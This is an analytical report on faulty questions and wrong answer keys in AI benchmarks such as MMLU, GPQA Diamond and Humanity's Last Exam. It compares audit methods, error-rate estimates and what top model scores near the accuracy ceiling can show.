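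Although 6.49 per cent of MMLU questions are faulty, a perfect model would score somewhat higher than 93.5 per cent, because it would match the keys on some ambiguous questions. But a score of 96 per cent is not clear evidence of more knowledge than a score of 95.

### How much of this is contested science?

Few of the faulty questions the audit found in MMLU appear to result from outdated knowledge or differing conventions. Most are ambiguous, and most of the rest have wrong keys. Outdated keys are spread across the error categories. One Astronomy question no longer has a correct option because of newer discoveries, and a US Foreign Policy question asks how many states are likely to have nuclear weapons "right now". Some Abstract Algebra questions depend on whether a ring must have a multiplicative identity, where conventions differ.

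The protocol has no category for contested questions, but the annotators noted some candidates. Two reputable sources disagreed on the answer to a Global Facts question about how corrupt political parties seemed to people in Ethiopia in 2013. Human Sexuality includes a question about Alexander the Great's probable sexuality. Even if every faulty question in these two subjects were contested, there would be only about 34, or 4 per cent of all faulty questions, and hardly any would be about natural science.

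This figure would rise to about a third if all the faulty Professional Law questions were contested. Gema and colleagues note that legal principles are open to interpretation and often have no definitive answer. But many of the faulty law questions only omit the jurisdiction, which rewording would fix, and law is not science. A reasonable guess is that contested science accounts for less than 5 per cent of the faults the audit found, or at most 0.3 per cent of MMLU.

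This estimate covers only the faulty questions. If a question is contested but a textbook supports the key, an annotator who follows the protocol will probably pass it. The 1980 ulcer question, for example, would have passed in 1980. We can't use the "expert" label to estimate how many such questions there are, because the count for that label is missing.

### How reliable the annotators were

The paper describes its annotators as experts but does not give their qualifications in the 57 subjects. Most of the authors are at universities or AI companies, and one is at the UK Health Security Agency. The annotators' qualifications matter little for spotting a missing photograph or a pandemic labelled "endemic" in MMLU, but they matter more for law questions or for deciding whether a plausible medical answer is correct.

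A single person seems to have judged most questions. Gema and colleagues report agreement among three annotators for only five subjects. They use Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question was faulty at all was 1.0 in Formal Logic and 0.95 in College Chemistry, but 0.71 in Logical Fallacies, 0.67 in Virology and 0.64 in Human Sexuality.

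These lower values reflect a fair amount of disagreement. Two annotators who each fault 57 per cent of Virology questions would agree on about 51 of 100 by chance. A kappa of 0.67 means that they agree on about 84 and disagree on the other 16. Virology's error rate would still be very high if all 16 were sound. In Human Sexuality, the same calculation gives about 10 disagreements in a sample with only 17 faulty questions, so that subject's rate is much less certain.

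The categories also omit duplicates. College Physics has an error rate of zero even though about a fifth of its questions were duplicates. The test set still has 8,342 unchecked questions, which matters to anyone who wants to correct MMLU rather than estimate its error rate.

### MMLU and MMLU-Redux in 2026

Researchers still use MMLU in 2026, partly to look for errors in it. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, from January, uses it to test a method of finding mislabelled questions. One reason for the interest in statistical methods is that Stanford AI Lab considers it prohibitively expensive to check benchmarks this large by hand. Researchers test these methods against the annotators' labels in MMLU-Redux. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compares its detector with those labels on 373 questions, only nine of which the annotators had faulted. Studies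 like this treat the annotators' labels as the answer key, so a detector that judges a question correctly is marked wrong if the annotators misjudged it.

Developers can also use MMLU-Redux as a benchmark. EvalScope's *MMLU-Redux*, part of a toolkit for testing models, describes it as a version of MMLU with corrected answers. In the original study, the annotators could suggest a better answer, but the researchers left MMLU's keys unchanged. A score on "MMLU-Redux" could therefore be based on corrected keys or on only the questions that passed, and the two kinds of score are not directly comparable. Correcting the key also does not fix a question that is missing its photograph.

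The original errors have spread to other benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor from 2024 that reuses MMLU questions, kept some of them even though its creators rechecked part of the material. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found faulty keys from MMLU-Pro in later benchmarks whose builders had assumed the keys were correct. Korea's counterpart to MMLU has needed a similar clean-up. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) lists unclear and incomplete questions, notation errors, and questions that reveal their answers.

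## What expert agreement shows about a key: GPQA

Most of MMLU's faults are copying errors, which a reviewer can often spot without knowing the subject. GPQA's developers paid specialists to write new questions and others to answer them before seeing the key. A wrong key in GPQA is therefore more likely to be an expert's mistake, and the main evidence that a key is correct is that other experts reached the same answer.

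### How the experts checked each question

An author writes a question with four options and explains the answer. An expert in the same field answers it without seeing the key, then reads the explanation and comments. The author can then revise the question. A second expert does the same with the revised version, but the author makes no further changes, so a problem that only the second expert notices stays in the question.

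Three non-experts, skilled people from other fields with unrestricted web access, then try the question to test whether it is "Google-proof" (the G and P of the name). *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that these non-experts spent over 30 minutes per question on average and matched the key 34 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

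David Rein, GPQA's lead author, describes the rule for the Diamond subset in a post on an NYU website. Either both experts must have matched the key, or one must have done so while the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts must also have answered incorrectly. Of the 546 questions in the "extended" set, the pool before this filtering, 198 qualified.

Rein's rough budget allows each expert 15 minutes per question. That is three times as long as HLE's reviewers had for each solution, but GPQA's experts had to produce their own answers, and 15 minutes is still short for a question that is supposed to be hard for people with doctorates.

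### From 65 to 74 per cent

Across the extended set, the experts' answers matched the key 65 per cent of the time. If every mismatch meant a bad question, 35 per cent would be unsound. But an expert can easily get a good question wrong, so Rein and his colleagues read all the experts' comments. In 25 per cent of the mismatches, the expert admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement gives

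65% + (25% × 35%) ≈ 74%,

and leaves up to 26 per cent of the questions under suspicion.

The expert disagreement rate, the share of items on which reviewers reject the key, therefore depends on which mismatches are counted. For GPQA, it is 35 per cent if all of them count and 26 per cent if mistakes the reviewers admitted are excluded.

Even 26 per cent is an estimate of the share of unsound questions, not a maximum. It is too high if experts make mistakes they don't notice, and too low if their answers match unsound keys. For example, if experts noticed every mistake they made on sound questions and matched unsound keys 30 per cent of the time, 74 per cent agreement would mean that only 63 per cent of the questions were sound.

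An expert's admission of a mistake is also weaker evidence for the key than a matching answer, because by then the expert has read the author's explanation. One of Rein's examples is a physics question that drew criticism on Twitter. It concerns a depolarising channel, a standard model of noise acting on a quantum bit, and refers to the Kraus operators of a "state". Kraus operators are matrices that describe a channel, so a state does not have any. The first expert did not object. "I made a careless mistake, indeed," they wrote, adding that they could have found the answer by elimination and liked the question a lot. The second expert pointed out the wording problem, but the only round of revision was already over.

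Rein adds that the coefficient √(1 − 3p/4) in the question should be √(3/4 − 3p/4). This correction is probably wrong too. If p is the strength of the noise, as it usually is, p = 0 should leave the quantum bit unchanged, which requires a coefficient of 1. The printed version gives 1 at p = 0, while the correction gives about 0.87. The question and its options may define p differently, since textbooks use more than one definition.

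The item is badly written, but its key still seems to be correct. A physicist told Rein that the keyed option was recognisably right because it met the general conditions that any such channel must meet. An expert can therefore match the key consistently.

### What two matching experts prove

An expert's match with a key is stronger evidence that the key is sound if experts rarely match unsound keys, but nobody has measured how often they do so for GPQA. The example below, for 1,000 questions, therefore uses assumed figures. It assumes that 74 per cent of keys are sound, and that an expert matches a sound key 85 per cent of the time and an unsound one 30 per cent of the time. The 30 per cent is slightly above the rate for guessing because some faulty questions still point towards their key.

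| Questions that remain | Sound | Unsound | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 740 | 260 | 74% |
| First expert matches the key | 629 | 78 | 89% |
| Both match, with independent errors | 535 | 23 | 96% |
| Both match, with shared errors | 535 | 62 | 90% |

If the experts' errors are independent, the second expert agrees with 30 per cent of the 78 unsound keys that the first expert missed, so 23 remain. In the last row, the second expert repeats the first expert's error 80 per cent of the time, so 62 remain. In that case, the second opinion raises confidence in the key by less than one percentage point.

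The assumed 85 per cent is slightly too high. Together with the other assumptions, it implies that experts match the key 71 per cent of the time overall, but GPQA's experts matched it 65 per cent of the time. Lowering the assumption to 77 per cent reproduces the 65 per cent and reduces the 96 per cent in the third row only to 95. The result therefore depends much more on whether the experts share their errors than on how skilled they are.

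GPQA's experts answered separately, so they could not copy from one another. They could still share errors learned from the same textbooks and lecturers. The real questions probably fall between the last two rows.

Diamond also includes questions where only one of the two experts matched the key. LabIndex, an online catalogue of AI benchmarks, gives the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3 per cent. Since the rule allows at most one miss per question, about 74 of the 198 questions must have qualified with one expert matching the key and the other making a demonstrable mistake.

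The keys to these questions are somewhat less certain. Suppose experts whose answer differs from a sound key admit a mistake half the time, and those whose answer differs from an unsound key wrongly concede 10 per cent of the time. These rates are consistent with GPQA, where experts acknowledged a mistake in 25 per cent of mismatches. Under the earlier assumptions, and with independent errors, a key with one match and one admission is about 90 per cent likely to be sound. Across both kinds of question, between 93 and 94 per cent of Diamond's keys would then be sound, leaving about 13 unsound items.

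The requirement that most non-experts fail slightly lowers the share of sound keys, because people also fail questions whose keys are wrong. If non-experts match 36 per cent of sound keys and 28 per cent of unsound ones, about 70 per cent of the questions with sound keys pass this filter, compared with 81 per cent of those with unsound keys. This would lower Diamond's share of sound keys by almost one percentage point. The effect would be larger in a benchmark that selected for difficulty without asking experts to answer.

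Rein estimates that between 74 and 100 per cent of Diamond questions are sound. He guesses that the true figure is near the top of that range, but says this is only intuition. To find out, he suggests, each question's author and the experts who answered it would have to discuss it and see whether they had understood it in the same way. This would reveal when an expert had picked the right letter for the wrong reason, unless the author had the same wrong reason.

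### A mistake that every expert shares

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 keys are false answers that 95 per cent of specialists in the field believe. The 30 per cent match rate does not apply to these keys, and two experts would both agree with about 18 of the 20.

Adding experts makes the problem worse if they all have to agree. With ten experts, about 12 of the 20 false keys are still approved, but only about 146 of the 740 sound keys are, because at least one of the ten usually gets a hard question wrong. Keys that repeat a popular mistake therefore rise from 3 per cent of the approved keys to nearly 8 per cent. A majority vote among the ten would keep the sound keys, but it would also approve practically all of the false ones.

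Agreement can't reveal a shared misconception, because experts who hold the same belief give the same answer whether the belief is true or false. The 1980 ulcer key would have passed review by two gastroenterologists or two hundred. Someone has to test the belief with a method that doesn't assume it, such as a new measurement or a derivation from more basic principles.

Some questions are more exposed than others to misconceptions shared across a field. If a physics question gives all the numbers and asks for an energy, any expert can repeat the calculation, and a shared misconception would have to be about something as basic as the formula. The answer to a question about why a disease develops or what a protein does may depend on a few studies that everyone cites. GPQA contains both kinds of question, and a figure for expert agreement across the whole benchmark combines them.

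### The accuracy ceiling

A benchmark with some unsound questions can still measure ability up to an accuracy ceiling, beyond which higher scores no longer indicate better science because the remaining questions are unsound. Rein proposes estimating this ceiling from the expert agreement rate, which gives 74 per cent for the extended set. Diamond's ceiling should be higher, since its selection removed many of the doubtful questions.

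A model's score has two parts:

score = (1 − e)a + em

Here e is the share of unsound items, a is the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and m is how often it matches the key on the unsound ones. If 8 per cent of the items are unsound, and a model answers every sound item correctly and matches a quarter of the unsound keys, it scores

0.92 × 100% + 0.08 × 25% = 94%.

The 25 per cent figure holds only if the model matches the keys of unsound items as often as it would by guessing. If all the unsound items had wrong keys, a model that knew the right answers would match none of them and score 92 per cent. If they all had two correct options, it might match half and score 96. A model that matched every unsound key would score 100, so a score above the ceiling is possible.

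Rein's explanation for scores well above the ceiling is that the models are predicting authors' mistakes. Some errors are easy to anticipate, such as an obvious typing error or a common misconception, and a model that recognises one can work out what the author meant to ask or believed. Rein considers this a useful skill in its own right, because many kinds of work involve understanding other people's errors. (Training on keys may also reward it, which is more worrying.)

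A model can also match an unsound key in less impressive ways and get the same score. It may have memorised some of GPQA's questions and keys, which have been available for download since 2023. Or it may have learned the same misconception as the question's writer, from the same textbooks, and so make the same mistake.

The formula also shows that matching unsound keys can raise a score long before it reaches the ceiling. With e at 8 per cent, a model gains about 2.8 points if its accuracy on sound items rises from 95 to 98 per cent, or if the share of unsound keys it matches rises from 25 to 60 per cent. Rein assumes that models learn to answer good questions before they learn to match bad keys. That seems likely for most questions, though MMLU's law and logic questions may be exceptions.

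Rein mainly argues that a few bad questions don't make a benchmark useless. For example, two models might answer 60 and 40 per cent of the sound questions correctly on a benchmark where 26 per cent of the questions are unsound. If both match a quarter of the unsound keys, they score about 51 and 36 per cent overall. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, but the better model is still clearly ahead.

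Small gaps between models' scores are less reliable. If two models differ by two points on sound questions, the weaker one can reach the same overall score by matching about six points more of the unsound keys. If only 8 per cent of keys were unsound, it would need to match 23 points more. Rein's defence therefore holds for the years when models scored far apart and far below the ceiling, but it weakens as their scores converge near the ceiling.

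He also warns that developers who pursue agreement for its own sake can get very high agreement by scraping questions from the internet or having models generate them, but the benchmark may then no longer measure what they care about. The photographs and equations missing from MMLU questions suggest that scraping does not guarantee high agreement either.

### Rechecking Diamond

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had new experts go through all 198 Diamond questions for *FindTheFlaws*, a dataset of correct and subtly flawed solutions for research on how people can supervise AI systems. GPT-4 rewrote each question writer's explanation as numbered steps, and an expert accepted, corrected or replaced the result. Seventeen of the 20 experts had doctorates in relevant fields.

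The team marked seven questions, or 3.5 per cent, as unreliable because its experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original experts had already expressed doubt. In three other cases, the new expert confirmed that the rewriting had introduced no errors but would not say whether the solution was correct.

These experts saw the key and an argument for it before judging the question, so they were more likely to accept the key than someone who had to answer without seeing it. Their task was to write and revise solutions, so they would have found unsound keys only incidentally. For both reasons, the true share of unsound items is probably above 3.5 per cent.

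*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives a similar figure using a different, statistical method. It uses the answers of 114 models to estimate how the chance of matching each key changes with a model's general ability. Stronger models normally match the key more often than weaker ones, so the key may be wrong when they match it less often. This happened on six of the 165 Diamond questions analyzed, and the strong models converged on another option.

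On the other benchmarks in that study, a strong language model judged 81 per cent of the questions with this pattern to be mislabelled or subjective. The researchers did not try to judge the GPQA questions, which need specialist knowledge, and counted their keys as correct. The pattern would also appear if a question contained a trap that caught only strong models because of their sophistication. The method also leaves out questions on which every generative model gave the same answer, so it would miss a false key if all the models gave the same wrong answer as the key.

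Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has looked at the Diamond questions that models still get wrong. According to LabIndex, it estimated that at least 90 per cent of Diamond is valid and that about 8 per cent, or about 16 questions, may be invalid. This second-hand account doesn't explain how Epoch AI judged each question, but the estimate is plausible. It is ten or so questions more than Recchia and colleagues found, which is about what one would expect from a reviewer who starts with the questions that models fail.

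Two higher figures rest on weaker evidence. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* is an unsigned summary of an audit by an unnamed researcher, who released cleaned versions of GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro. The 12 per cent is the highest rate for any of the three benchmarks, and the summary gives no separate figure for Diamond. It attributes the faults to formatting errors, wrong keys and questions with several valid answers, and reports that top models score around 98 per cent on the cleaned versions.

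That jump alone does not show that the removed keys were wrong. A model that matches 184 of the 198 Diamond keys scores 93 per cent. If an auditor removes ten of the 14 questions it missed, its score rises to 98 per cent (184 of 188), whether the ten keys were wrong or the model was. The audit is convincing only if the researcher chose the questions without looking at which ones top models had missed, or can show independently why each key is wrong. The researcher has published a list of reasons, which specialists could check.

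The highest estimate, that at least 26 per cent of Diamond is defective, comes from *Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), a report by an independent researcher who used a DeepSeek model, calculations in Python and manual review. The report's published summary gives two different minimum error rates for HLE, 47 and 58 per cent, so its figures need checking before use. It also counts missing parameters and transcription mistakes as defects, though an expert can often still work out the intended answer.

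### Diamond scores in 2026

GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on Diamond when the benchmark came out in 2023. In 2025, Epoch AI measured 84.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 87 per cent for xAI's Grok 4. The UK government's *GPQA*, a page of test results from December 2025, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 92.9 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* leaderboard in October 2026, at 96.3 per cent. Models with public weights score nearly as high. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, reported 94.2 per cent for the model, according to LLM Reference, which collects benchmark results.

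A model that scores 96.3 per cent misses about seven questions. For such a model, the formula shows what each estimate of the unsound share would imply. The last column assumes that the model answers every sound question correctly. If it gets some of those wrong, it must match even more of the unsound keys to reach the same score.

| Unsound share of Diamond | Source of the estimate | Accuracy ceiling, with m = 25% | Unsound keys matched at a score of 96.3% |
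|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Recchia and colleagues | 97.4% | None needed |
| 8% | Epoch AI, according to LabIndex | 94.0% | 54% |
| 12% | Daily News (maximum across benchmarks) | 91.0% | 69% |
| 26% | *Humanity's Last Hallucination* | 80.5% | 86% |

If 26 per cent of the items are defective, GPT-6 Astra's answers match the key on at least 86 per cent of them. This could happen if most of the defects are small and leave the intended answer obvious, or if the model has memorised the keys, but it is hard to believe if "defective" means that the key is wrong. If only 4 or 5 per cent of the items are unsound, the score needs no special explanation, because a model that guessed on those items and made almost no other mistakes would score about 96 per cent.

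The table doesn't show whether the top models have passed the ceiling, because the first two rows lead to different answers. Settling this would require checking which seven or so questions GPT-6 Astra misses. If they are largely the seven that Recchia and colleagues marked, the model has nearly perfect accuracy on the sound questions and Diamond has nothing left to measure. If they are different questions, the model is matching several keys that experts dispute.

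Differences between the leading models now mean very little. One question is worth half a percentage point, and the top two leaderboard entries, both GPT-6 Astra at different settings, are 0.2 points apart. In Epoch AI's 2025 tests, the standard errors were two to three points.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". Vals AI no longer adds new models to its *GPQA Diamond* page, where the top score is 95.45 per cent, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists Diamond as a legacy evaluation.

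Artificial Analysis says that experts with PhDs reach 65 per cent on Diamond, but that figure is for the extended set before filtering. The 81.3 per cent reported for Diamond is too high for a fair comparison, because the developers selected questions partly on whether those same experts had answered them correctly. A fairer figure is 69.7 per cent, which the UK government page gives as the human baseline. OpenAI obtained that result in 2024 by having people with PhDs answer the Diamond questions.

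The low human score makes unsound keys harder to find. If a new expert answered each Diamond question blind, their answers would probably differ from the key on about 60 of the 198 questions, and most of those keys would be sound. An audit would need several experts per question, more time for each expert, and written reasoning to compare. At GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, having five experts spend an hour on each question would cost about $99,000, close to the $120,000 cost of the whole benchmark. Rein expects recruitment to be as difficult as funding, because the people who know these subjects best already have good jobs and rarely need the extra income.

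## Humanity's Last Exam and the dispute over its error rate

GPQA's developers included a question in Diamond only if at least one expert had given the keyed answer without seeing it. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) had no such rule, and its organisers accepted questions that AI models had failed. A model can fail because the question is hard or because the key is wrong. In July 2025, FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted 29 per cent of HLE's chemistry and biology answers. HLE's organisers put the error rate in those fields at about 18 per cent.

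### How the difficulty filter concentrates wrong keys

Before submitting a question, a contributor had to test it on several leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A short-answer question could be submitted only if every model's answer differed from the key. On a multiple-choice question, one model could match the key, to allow for a lucky guess.

If the dichlorobutane question had been submitted with the correct key, 3, a model would probably have answered it correctly and the question would have been rejected. It would have passed with the wrong key, 4, if every model had correctly answered 3.

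Contributors had incentives to write questions the models would get wrong. Phan and colleagues offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone with an accepted question. FutureHouse blames these incentives for what it calls "gotcha" questions. But honest mistakes are enough to put wrong answers in the key, as some arithmetic shows.

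The organisers logged about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 got past the models. Suppose that 3 per cent of the attempts, or 2,100, had wrong keys, and that the models missed every one of those keys. The share of wrong keys among the questions that reached human reviewers would then be

2,100 ÷ 13,000 ≈ 16%.

The share of wrong keys rises more than fivefold because all of them get through, but only about one in six sound questions does (10,900 of 67,900).

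Nobody knows the real starting rate. If it were 1.4 per cent, Gema and colleagues' estimate for wrong keys in MMLU, the result would be about 8 per cent.

One question could also account for several attempts, because contributors could change a question that the models had answered and try again. The organisers encouraged this when a model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. If contributors averaged two attempts per question, there were only 35,000 questions. If 3 per cent of those had wrong keys and revision added no errors, there would be 1,050 wrong keys, or 8 per cent of the 13,000. But each revision could introduce an error, and a contributor who introduced one would probably stop there, because the models' answers would no longer match the key. If every attempt had its own 3 per cent chance of a wrong key, the figure would be 16 per cent again.

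The test would have rejected some wrong keys because a model made the same mistake as the author. If it rejected a fifth of them, 1,680 would remain, or 13 per cent. The keys rejected this way tend to be common misconceptions, which models learn from the same books as people. HLE should therefore have fewer keys that repeat a common misconception than its overall error rate suggests, and more that contain one person's mistake.

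The filter's effect on ambiguous questions is less certain. Contributors had to try each multiple-choice question without images on six models, and it passed only if no more than one model picked the author's option. Suppose two options are equally good. If each model picks one of the two at random, the question has a 7 in 64 chance of passing, or 11 per cent. That is lower than the overall pass rate of 19 per cent, so the filter would make such questions rarer. If all six models always agree with each other, the chance is 50 per cent and the filter would make such questions more common.

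Human reviewers then cut the 13,000 questions to about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set. If questions with wrong keys were half as likely to pass this review as those with correct keys, the share with wrong keys would fall from 16 per cent to about 9 per cent. Reviewers could probably filter short questions that well. They were much less likely to do so for questions with long derivations, because they did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

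Scale AI announced 3,000 public questions, and the organisers later reduced the set to 2,500. They paid the public to report errors until March 2025 and removed questions whose errors they could confirm. They also removed questions that a model could answer only with a search engine, if the answer was easy to find. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but it also removes some of the best-supported items, because published sources usually support a keyed answer that turns up in a search.

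### What each audit counted

*About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using its own AI agent for literature searches and independent specialists. The audit found that the literature contradicted about 30 per cent of the answers and supported about 50 per cent. The other 20 per cent were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on interpretation.

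FutureHouse put the share of contradicted answers at 29 per cent, plus or minus 3.7 points. If the audit covered every question of this kind, that margin can't come from sampling and presumably reflects doubt about some of the verdicts. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions. The company's own agent helped to choose them, so the set probably favours questions that such agents can answer.

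The HLE team has described its own audits in two ways. The preprint by Phan and colleagues reports two audits of 300 questions by "expert reviewers". *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version in *Nature*, reports two audits of 200 questions each by students from top American universities, who had to solve the questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. After the first round, the organisers removed or revised questions with similar problems, such as answers that depended on rounding. The second round produced a final "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4 per cent.

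With 200 questions, the sampling error on the 15.4 per cent rate is about five points either way. (No whole number out of 200 or 300 gives exactly 15.4 per cent, so the researchers presumably left out a few questions or weighted the results.) A student auditor can flag a wrong key only after getting far enough with the problem to doubt it, and HLE's questions typically need graduate-level expertise, so the true rate is more likely to be above 15.4 per cent than below it.

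*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) provides another figure. It studied whether AI models can find mistakes in other models' reasoning, which required physics questions with reliable keys. Yeadon is one of HLE's contributors, so the team was not hostile to the benchmark. They closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions, all short-answer and needing several steps of reasoning, and found that 16 had keys that were incorrect or physically impossible.

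| Audit | Questions | Reviewers | What counts against an item | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology, without images | AI agent and independent specialists | Published evidence contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues, whole benchmark | 200 or 300 per audit, depending on the version | Students or "expert reviewers", depending on the version | Objection stands after discussion with the author | 15.4% |
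| Phan and colleagues, biology, chemistry and health | A subset of these fields | Several reviewers per question | Objection stands after peer review | About 18% |
| The same subset, counted differently | The same | The same | One reviewer dissents | 25% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 in physics, without images | Physicists | Key is incorrect or physically impossible | 16% |

The physics figure covers only wrong keys. The team used 90 of the 99 questions in its main study and later dropped 11 of them because they contradicted themselves or had more than one defensible answer. One dropped question was about Basquin's law, which relates the load on a metal part to the number of cycles it survives. The answer depends on a maximum number of cycles that the question does not give. HLE's key assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard. Of the remaining 79 questions, 14 needed a corrected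 key. In total, 25 of the 90 questions were unsound, or 28 per cent.

"Humanity's Last Exam" describes its rate of 15.4 per cent as in line with other well-known benchmarks. That is true of GPQA's extended set, where up to 26 per cent of questions were suspect, but that was before the final selection of questions. The rates for finished benchmarks are lower. The estimate for MMLU is 6.5 per cent, and the more credible estimates for GPQA Diamond are between 3.5 and 8 per cent.

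### How many experts it takes to reject a key

"Humanity's Last Exam" makes three replies to FutureHouse, and the most persuasive is that a single reviewer is not enough. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the old paper or basic concept that confirmed the key. The paper reports an error rate of 25 per cent when one reviewer's objection is enough to count against a question, and 18 per cent when the objection has to survive peer review. The counting rule could therefore account for seven of the 11 percentage points between the paper's 18 per cent and FutureHouse's 29 per cent. The remaining four are small enough to be due to sampling error or the different choice of questions.

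If a single reviewer objected to 25 per cent of questions, and 18 per cent still had an objection after review, then about 72 per cent of these objections held up under the paper's own procedure. One reviewer's objection is not enough to justify deleting a question, but it is a strong reason to check the question again.

The standard is also stricter for rejecting a key than for accepting one. Several experts must agree before a key is rejected, but a key could enter HLE with the support of only the question's author and a reviewer who did not have to work through the solution. The question's author also takes part in the later discussion. This helps when the author knows a paper the reviewers have missed, but a wrong key can also survive because the author argues well or a student is reluctant to contradict them.

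*Humanity's Last Exam* also attributes the higher rate in medicine to physicians' frequent disagreement on complex health topics. This doesn't help defend the benchmark. If physicians disagree because the evidence is inconclusive, the question should not have a single answer key.

### Answers that rest on unpublished experience

Humanity's Last Exam deliberately includes questions that draw on contributors' own experiments, and it replies, correctly, that outsiders will often fail to confirm these answers in the literature. However, FutureHouse's 29 per cent is supposed to cover answers that the literature contradicts, and an unpublished result would usually be missing from the literature. The reply works better against individual verdicts, such as the one on the snakefly item, than against FutureHouse's method.

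A good argument for such questions is that a model can't have been trained on a result that exists only in someone's notebook, so a correct answer suggests that it can predict an experiment's result rather than recall it. That ability may be the most interesting thing for a benchmark of scientific ability to measure, and the contributor's measurement is the natural thing to compare the prediction with.

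Single experiments sometimes go wrong. Suppose that one in five of these unpublished results would not hold up if another laboratory repeated the work. A model that always predicted what really happens would then score about 80 per cent on these questions. It would be marked wrong on the rest because of contaminated samples and misread instruments, and nobody could tell these cases from real mistakes by a model.

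An answer that nobody else has checked can still be a reasonable key if somebody else could check it. For example, the contributor could share the data and protocol so that a second specialist could see whether the answer follows. If the only support is the contributor's memory of what usually happens in the lab, a match shows only that the model agrees with the contributor, and the answer should not count as a key until there is something to inspect. HLE's rules accept unpublished research but also ask for answers that experts in the field accept. It is hard to say how much of the dispute such questions explain without knowing how many there are.

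### Items that ask for the most plausible option

Humanity's Last Exam also replies that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, and that reviewers who did not know this looked for sources that would prove an answer outright. That could well have happened, and a check against the literature would then reject some fair answer keys.

This explanation can account for only part of the 29 per cent, because about three-quarters of HLE's questions are short-answer and have no options to compare. It also depends on the wording. If a question asks for the "most plausible" mechanism, the reviewer has misread it. If it asks only for the mechanism, the author has left out the words that would make the key correct, and the item is ambiguous. HLE instructed reviewers to look for "an objectively correct, univocal answer", so it was reasonable for outsiders to apply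 that standard.

### HLE-Verified

In February 2026 a team at the Chinese company Alibaba released a corrected version of the whole benchmark. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's two-stage correction process.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, the key and the written solution separately. Several leading models attempted each question eight times, which showed where their answers consistently differed from the key. In-house experts then kept an item only if they had positive evidence that the question and key were sound. They kept 668 items unchanged.

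In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections to the items that looked repairable. Models generated further corrections, and in-house experts chose among the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised items. The other 689 were labelled "uncertain".

Many of the revisions affect only the written solution, which plays no part in grading, so the 73 per cent figure can't be taken as the share of HLE that is faulty. The paper gives no count of the items whose question or key changed, but the scores allow an estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on those items and 9.95 points on the whole benchmark. If its results on the other items stayed the same, the changed items make up 9.95 ÷ 38.0, or 26 per cent, of the total. The same calculation gives 26 per cent for four of the other six models in the table, and 24 and 29 per cent for the remaining two. So the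 team seems to have changed the question or key of about a quarter of the items. Some of those changes only repaired notation, but some of the 689 uncertain items may also be faulty.

The table shows how seven models scored on the original and the corrected items, leaving out questions with images. "Changed items" are those with a new question or answer key.

| Model | Accuracy, all items | Accuracy, changed items | Calibration error, changed items |
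|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 14.2% → 48.2% | 70 → 39 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% → 38.2% | 14.2% → 48.5% | 79 → 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% | 83 → 47 |

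Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the changed items, although DeepSeek's overall gain is a little higher. The models' order stays the same, apart from a tie that the corrections break. Anyone who used HLE in early 2026 to pick the best of these models would have picked the same one with the corrected keys, but would have underestimated all of them by relying on the original keys.

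Calibration error also falls sharply, but this mostly reflects the gain in accuracy. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's accuracy rises by 38 points and its calibration error falls by 35. For Gemini 3 Pro both figures are about 30, and the other models show the same pattern, which is to be expected if wrong keys had made them look overconfident. The models' stated confidence is more informative because it doesn't depend on the key. On items where the team had repaired a faulty question, average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points, which suggests that the new wording was clearer.

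### Whether the new keys are better

Most of the models do better on the corrected items than on the rest of the benchmark. From the figures in the table, GPT-5.2 scored about 40 per cent on the unchanged items and 52 per cent on the corrected ones, while Grok scored about 24 and 43 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro scored nearly the same on both. The gap between the weaker and stronger models is also much smaller on the corrected items.

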